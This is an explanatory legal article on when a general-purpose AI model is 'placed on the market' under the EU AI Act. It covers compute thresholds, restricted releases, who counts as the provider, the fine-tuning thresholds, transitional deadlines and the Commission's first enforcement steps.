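# When a general-purpose AI model is "placed on the market" under the EU AI Act

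## The legal test and where it comes from

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots and coding assistants. Its duties fall on a model's provider and generally begin when the provider first places the model on the Union market. But developers of the largest models may have to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, before training ends, and lawyers disagree about how this rule applies to models that a company uses only in-house.

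### Models, systems and two thresholds

An AI model on its own is not yet a product. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* relies on recital 97 of the Act for this point. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law. They help to interpret the articles but cannot override them.) Models are "essential components of AI systems", but they need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. For example, a trained network that continues text is a model, while the website around it, with its text box, accounts and content filters, is a system. The Act has separate rules for models and systems, and one company is often the provider of both.

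Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and that other developers can build into many products. The article sets no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) added one in an indicative test. Training must have used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps developers count to measure training compute), and the model must be able to generate language, or images or video from text.

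The 10^23 FLOP threshold follows from recital 98, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the fragments of text a model learns from. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, gives this approximation in its April 2025 working paper, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. On that formula, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission allows for exceptions on both sides of the threshold. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and a broadly capable model is general-purpose even if its training compute falls below the threshold.

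The Act itself sets the higher threshold. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". That makes it a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra safety duties unless it can rebut the presumption. A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on the same 17 trillion tokens would be almost exactly at this threshold.

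The definition of a general-purpose AI model also depends on market placement. Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. A model that a laboratory uses only for experiments is therefore not yet a general-purpose AI model in law, whatever it can do.

### The definition, piece by piece

Under Article 3(9), placing on the market means "the first making available" of a system or a general-purpose model on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supply "for distribution or use" on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by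 the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to either definition.

The Act's wording is nearly the same as the wording EU product law has used since 2008 for products such as machinery, toys and lifts. The European Commission explains it in a handbook, the *Blue Guide* (2022). The handbook has no legal force, but ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), a notice from the British accountancy body, calls it "key to interpreting" the product rules. In its AI guidelines, the Commission asks readers to interpret "placing on the market" in line with the guide.

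The table takes the elements one at a time, with hypothetical examples.

| Element | What it lets in | What it keeps out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | A developer opens an API (a programming interface) to EU customers in March | The same model reaches a phone app in June, which is a further making available |
| Supply | A contract gives a hospital access to a finished model | A developer takes pre-orders for a model still in training |
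| Distribution or use | A reseller receives a copy to pass on and never runs it | A testing firm receives a pre-release copy to look for faults |
| Union market | A Californian service bills French customers in euros | A traveller in Lisbon opens a Korean-language service that takes only Korean payment |
| Commercial activity | A research non-profit regularly releases models for companies to build on | A hobbyist uploads a single model |
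| Paid or free | A company offers its chatbot at no charge | Nothing; the words only remove a defence |

"First" means first anywhere in the EU. The European Commission's Blue Guide treats the EU as a single market for this purpose, so a model launched in Ireland has also been placed on the market for Germany, and any later supply is only "making available".

The Act does not define "supply". Under the Blue Guide, supply requires an offer or agreement between at least two persons to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in a product after it has been manufactured. Sale, loan, hire, leasing and gift all qualify, and physical handover is not required. An advertisement can be enough if the product already exists, but an offer to make something later is not enough.

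Two separate exclusions can cover outside testing. The Blue Guide does not count the transfer of pre-production units for testing or validation as placing on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before market placement from the Act's scope, but not testing "in real world conditions". A closed test at a testing firm probably qualifies under both, but a public beta with ordinary users in Germany would be much harder to defend under either.

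The offer must target end users in the Union, but the provider can have its seat anywhere, since Article 2(1)(a) covers companies in third countries. The European Commission's Blue Guide lists the signs of targeting: the areas to which the seller delivers, the languages on the site and the means of payment. A website that delivers to the EU, takes payment from EU customers and uses EU languages meets the test, but it is not enough that people in a Member State can open the site.

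"Commercial activity" is the loosest element. The Blue Guide describes it as "providing goods in a business related context", and non-profits can fall within it. Whether they do depends, case by case, on how regularly they supply products, what the product is and what they intend. Occasional supply by charities or hobbyists normally doesn't count. For models, the compute threshold already excludes some of these suppliers. The AI Office first proposed 10^22 FLOP. The European Commission raised this to 10^23 because several of its reference models below that figure came from academic groups and research non-profits that had trained them only for research, and it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. Few hobbyists train a model from scratch above this threshold, so the hard cases will be well-funded non-profits and public research institutes.

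Other EU laws are more lenient towards non-profits. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, cites recital 14 of the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which starts from the position that non-profits supplying free and open-source software are not acting in a business context. Article 3(10) of the AI Act has no such starting point, so a free release by a non-profit goes through the same case-by-case test as any other release.

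### Where rules for physical goods fit badly

The AI Act's transitional rule only makes sense if a model has one date of placing on the market, however many copies follow. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the guidelines. The Commission's Blue Guide, written mainly for goods that leave a factory one at a time, instead applies "placing on the market" to each individual unit, not to a type. If a toy maker has sold a million dolls when a new safety rule starts to apply, the next doll it places on the market must still meet that rule. Applied to software, this approach would make every download of an old model a new placing, which is incompatible with the transitional rule.

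This raises the problem of what counts as one model. Product law assumes that a product is finished before it is supplied, and it has a test for later changes. A software update creates a new product only if (1) it alters the original functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, (2) it changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk, and (3) someone then makes the updated product available. AI developers keep training a model long after release. For the original developer, the European Commission chose a much simpler rule. A model's life begins at the start of its large pre-training run, the main run on bulk data that builds its general abilities, and everything the same provider does to it afterwards belongs to the same model. The AI Office had proposed a stricter rule in the draft, under which a developer's own modification would create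 a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. That is 0.03% of the compute used to train a model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and large developers would have exceeded it constantly.

Remote access also fits awkwardly, because a customer who calls a model through an API gets neither ownership nor possession of it, only a contractual right to send queries. The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on the provider's servers. The Blue Guide is not quite consistent on whether such a right is enough. Its section on making available refers to "any other right", with a footnote excluding intellectual property rights, while its section on placing on the market refers to "any other property right". On a strict reading, the second phrase might exclude API access, and the footnote might exclude a bare software licence. Recital 97 removes most of the doubt by listing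 APIs, software libraries and direct downloads among the ways to place a model on the market. The recital takes precedence over the Blue Guide on this point because it is part of the Act.

The targeting test is harder to apply to free downloads. In one passage of the Blue Guide, the European Commission looks for a website with "an ordering and shipping system". Someone who uploads model weights to a public repository takes no orders, ships nothing and asks for no payment, and people can download the weights from anywhere. The page is usually in English, which is an official EU language but also the default language of the field. In the guidelines, the Commission counts a first upload "for direct download on the Union market" as placing the model on the market, but it doesn't explain how such an upload differs from one that Europeans can merely access. A cautious developer would assume that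 an open upload with no geographic restriction counts.

### Two triggers for systems, one for models

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but it covers providers of general-purpose models only when they place those models on the market. The definition of "provider" in Article 3(3) makes the same distinction, so a drafting error seems unlikely.

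Under Article 3(11), putting into service means supplying a system for first use to a deployer (whoever uses the system under their own authority) or "for own use in the Union". A bank in Frankfurt that builds a credit-scoring system and runs it on its own loan applications has put a system into service, even though nobody outside the bank receives it. The AI Act expressly covers own use only for systems, so there is no matching provision for a developer that runs a bare model on its own servers. This is consistent with the Blue Guide, under which a product made for one's own use is not placed on the market unless the legislation in question covers own use, as the machinery rules do.

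Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and then markets that system or puts it into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Pistillo finds relying on this recital more persuasive than reading "placing on the market" to cover in-house use directly, since that reading would erase most of the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service". A small difference in wording, noted in the commentary, also supports keeping the terms apart: Article 3(11) uses "in the Union" where Article 3(10) uses "on the Union market".

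### The standing of the guidelines

Much of this rests on documents that do not bind providers. In the guidelines, the European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively and that each case needs its own assessment. But the Commission also says it will base enforcement on its own reading, and it alone can enforce the chapter on general-purpose models. A provider that reads Article 3(10) more narrowly may be right but still have to prove it before the Court after the Commission has acted.

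The AI Office consulted on its draft of the guidelines from 22 April to 22 May 2025. The Commission showed a later version to the Member States on 30 June, and the guidelines appeared on 18 July. Pistillo cites section 3.1.2 of the final version, C(2025) 7719, for the examples of placing on the market, which are in the same section of the July text.

Two changes after the consultation are relevant to the definition. First, the July text adds "for the first time on the Union market" to the AI Office's draft examples of a model "made available via" an API or a cloud service, which brings them into line with Article 3(9). The second change, which has larger consequences, is to the ninth and last example. In the draft, this was a model integrated into the provider's own products or services on the market. The July text replaced it with a model used for internal processes that are essential to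 a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the Union. The list includes no reason for this change.

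## The ways a model reaches the market, and who answers for it

Recital 97 of the AI Act gives a short list of ways to place a model on the market, which the European Commission extends to nine examples in paragraph 53 of its July 2025 guidelines. In eight, someone outside the company receives a copy of the model, remote access to it, or a product that contains it. The ninth is the use of a model for certain internal processes, which requires no outside recipient.

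The list is illustrative, and each case still needs its own assessment. A developer cannot avoid placing a model on the market merely by using a delivery method outside the nine listed. An API that only a contracted testing firm can reach may not count as placing the model on the market, even though APIs are on the list.

### Copies, remote access and finished products

Four of the examples involve copies of the model: a software library or package, an upload to a public catalogue or repository, a physical copy, and installation on a customer's own infrastructure. Installation suits a bank or hospital that won't send its data to outside servers. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, even if nobody downloads it.

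Two examples involve remote access, through an API or a cloud computing service, so the customer never holds the weights. The difference between the two is mostly commercial. API customers often deal with the developer directly, while cloud customers typically use a platform that hosts models from many developers.

The last two are a web chatbot and a mobile app. Their inclusion means that a company selling only a finished product cannot argue that it has not placed its model on the market. An app may store a small model on the phone or send queries to a large one on a server, and the Commission does not distinguish between the two.

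Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, points out that all eight examples are tied to the Union market. A launch elsewhere therefore doesn't count. If a chatbot launches in the United States in January and in Italy in May, its model is on the Union market from May.

The form of release matters more for what the Commission can do afterwards. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A provider can close an API quickly, but it cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, concludes from the case of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that the duty to appoint a representative in the EU meant little once users were sharing copies of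 the weights with each other.

### Release to a few selected customers

Claude Mythos Preview raised the question of how small a release can be and still count as placing a model on the market. Anthropic held the model back from the public in spring 2026 because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. Instead, it gave access to a group of technology and security companies under the name Project Glasswing, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a note by the law firm CMS.

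Article 3(10) sets no minimum number of recipients. The Blue Guide's test for supply, which EDANA's *The Implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation* reproduces for the nonwovens industry, refers to "two or more" persons, but the supplier is one of them, so one customer is enough. The Commission's example of a copy on "a customer's own infrastructure" also needs only one customer. Vetting customers does not change this. GGI, an alliance of professional firms, treats staged access and vetted users as ways to reduce risk under the Code of Practice, the voluntary rulebook for complying with the Act. On that view, a developer that vets its customers is still supplying the model.

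A developer has better arguments about place and purpose. If every recipient is outside the Union and uses the model there, nothing has reached the Union market. Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU in April, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026). But if a US company received access and its engineers in Dublin used the model, the supply would look at least partly "for use" in the Union.

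CMS suggests that Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for research and testing before a model is placed on the market, but this seems optimistic. The exemption ends when the model is placed on the market, so it can't settle whether giving the partners access counted as placing it there. The partners were also given access to deal with vulnerabilities in real software, which is closer to using a product than to testing one.

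CMS also asks whether the Act could reach a model that its developer blocks in the EU but that someone uses to attack computers there. The Act covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems when the output is used in the Union. That rule doesn't mention models, so an attack from abroad would not by itself place the model on the market.

The Commission's reported statements in 2026 do not settle whether a restricted release counts as placing a model on the market. On 17 April, Regnier pointed to Anthropic's commitment to the Code of Practice and said this included assessing risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to Mobile World Live. He was describing a duty under the Code, which leaves open whether the model was placed on the market. In May, Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said the Commission was assessing the implications in light of EU policies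 and legislation (Reuters, *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says*, 2026).

By June, Regnier was speaking of highly capable models that "reach the market". Euronews (2026) reported the remarks in a story about two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also restricted to selected users at first. But Regnier was talking about cybersecurity, so the phrase is weak evidence of a legal position. In September, Cornelißen notes, the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, although the legal answer depends on that.

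Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic also planned to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing. A month later, the Commission said this had not led to "effective access", in a statement quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). If ENISA only evaluated the model, the testing exclusions would probably apply. If it used the model to protect European networks, Anthropic would find it much harder to deny that it had supplied the model for use in the Union, even if it charged nothing.

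### Who counts as the provider

Under Article 3(3), the provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The European Commission works through four situations:

- A company that develops a model and places it on the market is the provider.
- If an insurer pays a laboratory to build a model and then markets it, the insurer is the provider.
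- If a developer uploads its model to a repository that another company hosts, the developer is the provider and the host is not.
- If a consortium has a model built by several organisations and places it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself.

Who counts as a model's provider matters because the Act defines importers and distributors only for AI systems. If the provider of a model is out of reach, the Commission cannot turn to a distributor instead. The definition of provider also leaves a gap when a thief posts stolen weights online, because the thief did not develop the model and the developer did not supply it.

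A developer does not become a provider just by being based in the EU. For example, a Paris laboratory that serves only customers in Canada has not placed a model on the EU market. The European Commission's Blue Guide treats goods made in the EU only for export the same way.

### Models inside other companies' products

The provider of a model and the provider of the system that incorporates it can be different companies, each with its own duties, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. Paragraphs 56 to 59 of the guidelines set out who is responsible for what. The table applies these paragraphs to hypothetical companies, assuming each model is new to the Union market.

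| Situation | When the model is placed | Model provider | System provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Lyon company builds its own model into its own assistant and sells it in France | When the assistant launches | Lyon company | Lyon company |
| A US developer supplies a model to a Munich firm, which builds a legal research tool | When the Munich firm is first given the model | US developer | Munich firm |
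| A US developer supplies a model to a Canadian app maker with no territorial limit, and the app launches in Spain | When the app launches in Spain | US developer | Canadian app maker |
| The same, but the US developer has clearly excluded the Union market | When the app launches in Spain | Canadian app maker | Canadian app maker |

The Canadian cases are the difficult ones. Suppose the US developer and the app maker sign a contract in January with no terms on territory, and the app launches in Canada in March. The EU's model rules don't apply yet. In September the app maker adds a Spanish version and starts charging customers in euros. The model is now on the Union market and the US developer is its provider, perhaps without knowing it. The developer could be in breach on the first day, because a provider from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative before placing a model on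 the market.

If the developer's contract excludes the Union market and the app maker launches in Spain anyway, the app maker is responsible for a model it didn't train. Among other things, it must publish a summary of the training content. Despite having broken the contract, it would probably need the developer's help to write the summary.

Neither outcome fits the definition of a provider well. Without the exclusion, the provider is the US developer, which supplied nobody in the Union. With it, the provider is the app maker, which neither developed the model nor had it developed. The European Commission justifies the rule as a way to ensure that all general-purpose models used in the Union comply with the Act. It also cites Article 3(10), on supply "for distribution or use on the Union market". A licence with no territorial limit arguably fits those words, because it lets the customer distribute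 the model in Spain.

The US developer could use product law to argue against this. Under the Blue Guide, the manufacturer of a finished product is responsible for the compliance of the whole product, including any other product inside it. By that logic, the app maker would be responsible for everything in its app. If the Commission fined a US developer in this situation, the developer would have a respectable case before the Court of Justice.

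### How far an exclusion protects the developer

The exclusion must be "clear and unequivocal" and cover both distribution and use of the model on the Union market, including its integration into systems meant for that market. The Commission doesn't say what form the exclusion should take. A contract clause excluding the EU may be enough in theory, but a developer undermines it by knowingly billing the app maker for traffic from Madrid.

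Other Commission guidance suggests that conduct matters as well as contracts. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm briefing, warns that restrictions in usage terms may not be enough to keep a provider outside the Act. It also quotes a more lenient passage from the Commission's transparency guidelines, under which "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" downstream use should not trigger duties on its own. Both points concern AI systems and their output, so they apply to model licences only by analogy. A cautious developer would combine the clause with technical blocks and act on breaches it discovers.

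An exclusion in a Canadian contract, for example, is also useless if the developer has already opened the model to European customers by another route, such as an API launched in France.

Some licences exclude the EU. Tencent's community licences for several of its Hunyuan models leave the EU out of the licensed territory and forbid use outside that territory. Meta's 2024 restriction on the multimodal Llama 3.2 models is narrower. It withholds the licence from people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there, but does not apply to end users of products that contain the models. A Canadian app maker could therefore build on one of these Llama models and launch in Spain without breaching the restriction. Meta's wording would probably fail the Commission's test, which requires the exclusion to cover integration into products for the EU market.

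Tencent's wording comes closer, but the company also publishes weights on public repositories that Europeans can reach. The Commission hasn't said whether a licence term is enough when anyone can download the weights. A licence that excludes a whole region is also unlikely to count as free and open-source under the guidelines, in which case the developer would lose the exemptions the Act gives to open models.

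### When a modifier becomes a provider

Companies often modify a model before they build on it, usually by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller dataset). Under Recital 97, this can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the company that made the changes becomes the new model's provider. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes part of this uncertainty to the lack of a clear definition of an AI model.

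The European Commission considers someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model to be the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modifier used more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier becomes a provider by using more than 10^24 FLOP to modify it. For a model with 100 billion parameters, approximating compute as 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 5 trillion tokens for the original training, and the modifier would need about 1.7 trillion more to exceed that threshold. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens would use 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.06% of the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the test at present and calls the test "primarily forward-looking".

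A modifier may not know the original figure and may have no way to estimate it. The Commission then substitutes a third of the relevant legal or indicative threshold:

- For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The lower figure applies to the model in the example because it is below 10^25 FLOP, assuming the Commission has not designated it as posing systemic risk. That figure is 30 times stricter than the threshold based on the model's actual training compute, so about 56 billion tokens of fine-tuning would make the modifier a provider. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore put its customers at a disadvantage, and a company planning a large modification has good reason to ask for the compute figure first.

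A modifier's duties are lighter than those of an original provider. The modifier documents only its changes, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. The duties are heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

Compute is a poor measure of how some changes affect a model's risk. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards can take little compute, yet it may alter the risk far more than a long training run on medical texts. The one-third figure in the guidelines is only indicative, which leaves some room for such cases, but in its questions and answers the European Commission presents it as the specific condition for becoming a provider. A company that stays below a third therefore has strong grounds to think it will not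 count as one.

It is less clear who is then responsible for the modified model. The original provider is responsible for changes it makes or has others make on its behalf, which does not include an independent customer's fine-tuning. If the customer fine-tunes through the provider's API, the European Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. That could make the original provider responsible, because it controls the weights. A customer who downloads the weights controls them, and if the change is below the one-third threshold, there may be no model provider responsible for it.

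## What the date of placing decides

Most of a provider's duties start on the date of placing. They cover documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety. The date also determines how long the provider has to comply.

### The duties

The table combines the European Commission's *General FAQ* with the guidelines.

| Duty | Who owes it | Timing | Open-source release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
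| Technical documentation for the AI Office, on request | Every provider | From placing, with updates throughout the model's life | Exempt |
| Information for downstream firms | Every provider | From placing, with updates throughout the model's life | Exempt |
| Copyright policy | Every provider | Throughout the model's life | Not exempt |
| Public summary of training content | Every provider | No later than placing | Not exempt |
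| Representative in the EU | Providers based outside the EU | Before placing | Exempt |
| Notification to the Commission | Providers of models with systemic risk | Within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that the model will meet it | Not exempt |
| Evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Providers of models with systemic risk | Throughout the model's life | Not exempt |

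An open model with systemic risk gets none of the exemptions.

The technical documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The public summary must follow a Commission template. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025), a law firm briefing, explains that the provider has to name the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, by amount of content. If the provider later trains the model on more data, it may have to update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change.

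### Why a free download still counts

Free supply counts under Article 3(10), and the open-source exemptions support this reading. Parliament and the governments would have had no reason to exempt open releases from some duties if no duties applied to them.

The copyright policy and the training summary are still required because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data behind them. To qualify for the other exemptions, a developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The model's licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission rejects licences that limit use to research or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences require such an agreement above 700 million monthly users. Safety restrictions are acceptable if they are proportionate and don't discriminate.

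The developer also can't monetise the model, for example by charging for commercial use or by offering the model only on the developer's own website with paid advertising. The developer can still offer optional paid support.

Placing a model on the market requires a commercial activity, but a company can act commercially without monetising that particular model, for instance by giving it away to attract customers to its other services. Such a company has placed the model on the market and may still qualify for the exemptions.

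### Three dates

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A provider that places a new model on the market after that date must comply immediately, although the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. Providers of models placed before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but not the start of enforcement for general-purpose models (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

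The rules were binding during the first year, although nobody could enforce them. The Commission promised to treat Code of Practice signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. It now says it will fine providers "who are not fully compliant" on 2 August 2026. A provider that broke the rules in late 2025 but fixed the problem by that date therefore seems unlikely to be fined.

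Providers of older models also get some lasting relief. They don't have to retrain those models, or make them "unlearn" material, if this is impossible for past training, if information about the training data is missing, or if recovering it would take disproportionate effort. They must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and training summary.

### Updates to an older model

Developers often update a model after releasing it. The guidelines treat a provider's later versions from the same large pre-training run as the same model, so the date of the first release matters for years.

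Suppose a developer opens an API to Irish customers on 10 July 2025. In March 2026 it releases a much stronger version under a new name. It made this version by training the same base model further on reasoning and coding, without a new pre-training run. Under the Commission's approach, this is still the July 2025 model, so the developer can argue that it has until August 2027 to comply.

Another developer finishes training a new model in May 2025 and launches it in the EU on 20 August 2025. The developer must meet the duties from launch day and has faced possible fines since 2 August 2026. Finishing training before the cut-off doesn't change this, because only the date of placing matters.

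Oddly, the version from March 2026 has the later deadline, though it is newer and may be more capable. If the July model was above 10^25 FLOP, the extra time seems to apply to its safety duties too.

Clifford Chance thinks the one-model rule supports this argument but does not fully settle it. More directly, the guidelines provide that the transitional rule "covers such models throughout their entire lifecycle". This most naturally means that updates keep the later deadline, but it could also mean that the provider must make the model's whole lifecycle comply by August 2027, including training it did years before.

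The Court of Justice might be less generous. Recital 97 refers to models that someone modifies or fine-tunes "into new models", and it doesn't limit this to changes by outsiders. EU courts also tend to read exceptions such as transitional rules narrowly, and a developer releasing a new version in 2026 had plenty of time to prepare. Clifford Chance's reading also creates an awkward difference in treatment, because a customer that substantially modifies the July model in 2026 would owe duties for its version without waiting for 2027, while the original developer could make the same change and keep the later deadline.

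A new large pre-training run clearly creates a new model. It is less clear whether resuming bulk training of an existing model on several trillion more tokens does too. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, raises a similar problem. The Commission mentions it as a reason models are hard to tell apart, but doesn't work through an example.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off. The duties applied immediately if the model came from a new pre-training run, but OpenAI could claim the 2027 deadline if it built GPT-5 on the base of a model already available in Europe. OpenAI did not identify the run in its launch documents, so outsiders could not tell which case applied. No provider is publicly known to have disputed this question with the Commission, though any disagreement would probably begin in confidential talks with the AI Office.

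For now, a provider with good records can probably rely on the later deadline when dealing with the Commission, which wrote the one-model rule. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to document which of their models they treat as older and why. The advantage ends in August 2027, however the Court would have ruled.

### What a provider owes before launch

A developer may have to notify the European Commission long before it places a model on the market. Suppose a developer decides on 5 January to reserve chips for a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold for systemic risk. It plans to start pre-training on 1 March and launch the model in Europe in November. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the run begins, because they have to plan and allocate it in advance. This developer knows on 5 January that the model will cross the threshold, so its notification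 is due by 19 January, about six weeks before training starts and more than nine months before launch.

The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so the true figure here could be between 2.8 × 10^25 and 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate includes compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples the developer throws away, but not compute used for evaluations or failed experiments.

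A developer that expects to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't need to notify yet, but it has to keep counting. If it later uses another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for fine-tuning, the total rises to 1.05 × 10^25 and the duty to notify applies, even if the model is already on sale.

A developer can use its notification to argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must prove this and can't rely on planned safeguards. The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the developer fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the developer.

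Safety work also starts before the model is placed on the market. Under Recital 114, providers should assess and mitigate systemic risks "along the entire model's lifecycle", which on the Commission's definition begins with the large pre-training run. Under the guidelines, the extra duties apply from the moment a model meets the condition for systemic risk. If the example run proceeds steadily from March to the end of June, it passes 10^25 FLOP after about a month.

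### A provider with nothing on the market

Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place general-purpose models on the market, but in April this developer has not placed the model on any market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, concludes from the definitions, read together, that duties such as documentation, testing and incident reporting apply only once a model has been placed on the market. It describes this as a structural gap.

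If a developer became a provider only once it placed a model on the market, the Act's notification rule would make little sense. Article 52(1) requires notice when "it becomes known" that a model will meet the threshold, which will often be before anyone can use it. It is more workable to treat a developer that plans to sell a model in the EU as its future provider. The Commission's wording fits this reading. For models in training or planning in August 2025, it expected notification from those acting "with a view to placing the model on the market".

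If the developer cancels the European launch in September, it is unclear whether the company was ever a provider of that model, or whether the Commission could fine the company for missing the notification in January.

If someone steals the weights in April, the two readings differ on whether the developer must report it. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights, as incidents that providers must report. On the strict reading, the developer has no such duty for this model until launch, while on the lifecycle reading it must report the theft without undue delay. Either way, leaving the safety work until November would be reckless, because the duties will apply on launch day and thorough evaluations take time.

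Signatories of the Code of Practice have accepted much of this work voluntarily. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Code's safety chapter calls for two main documents:

- The Safety and Security Framework sets out how the company will assess and limit systemic risks. The company must confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market.
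- The Model Report describes a particular model and the results of its risk assessment. The AI Office should receive it by the time of placing, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

Signatories also run lighter evaluations at set points during development and a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market. They send both documents to the AI Office through a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page with filing instructions.

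These deadlines make small releases risky. If a company gives one European customer early access weeks before the public launch, it may have placed the model on the market at that point, and its Model Report could be late by the launch.

Companies that don't sign the Code must show the AI Office how they comply by other means. The Commission suggests they compare their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

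### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a provider to reduce risks. In serious cases, it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. One with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover.

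The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about their practices, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The formal powers are for cases where these dialogues are not enough. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. Whether it can require an evaluation of a model that the developer does not plan to release in the EU depends on the same disputed scope rule.

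The first formal requests for information went out in late August 2026, probably on the 24th, though accounts differ on the day. Mätzler gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and as a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, he was well placed to know. It also fits Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's statement, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* of 26 August, that the Commission had first used its powers that week. The later dates seem to come from public statements about the requests. Huxiu reports that Virkkunen confirmed them on 29 August, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, says the Commission announced them on 1 September.

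Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients of the requests across the US, Europe and Asia. According to Euractiv, some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft by people or AI. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said that not every provider received this request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

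The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the training summary. This had been a problem for months, and Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* had already described major developers as slow to comply. A missing summary is not necessarily a breach if the model was on the market before August 2025. If a company makes that argument, the AI Office would have to decide whether the current version is still the same model. These requests may be the first real test of the one-model rule.

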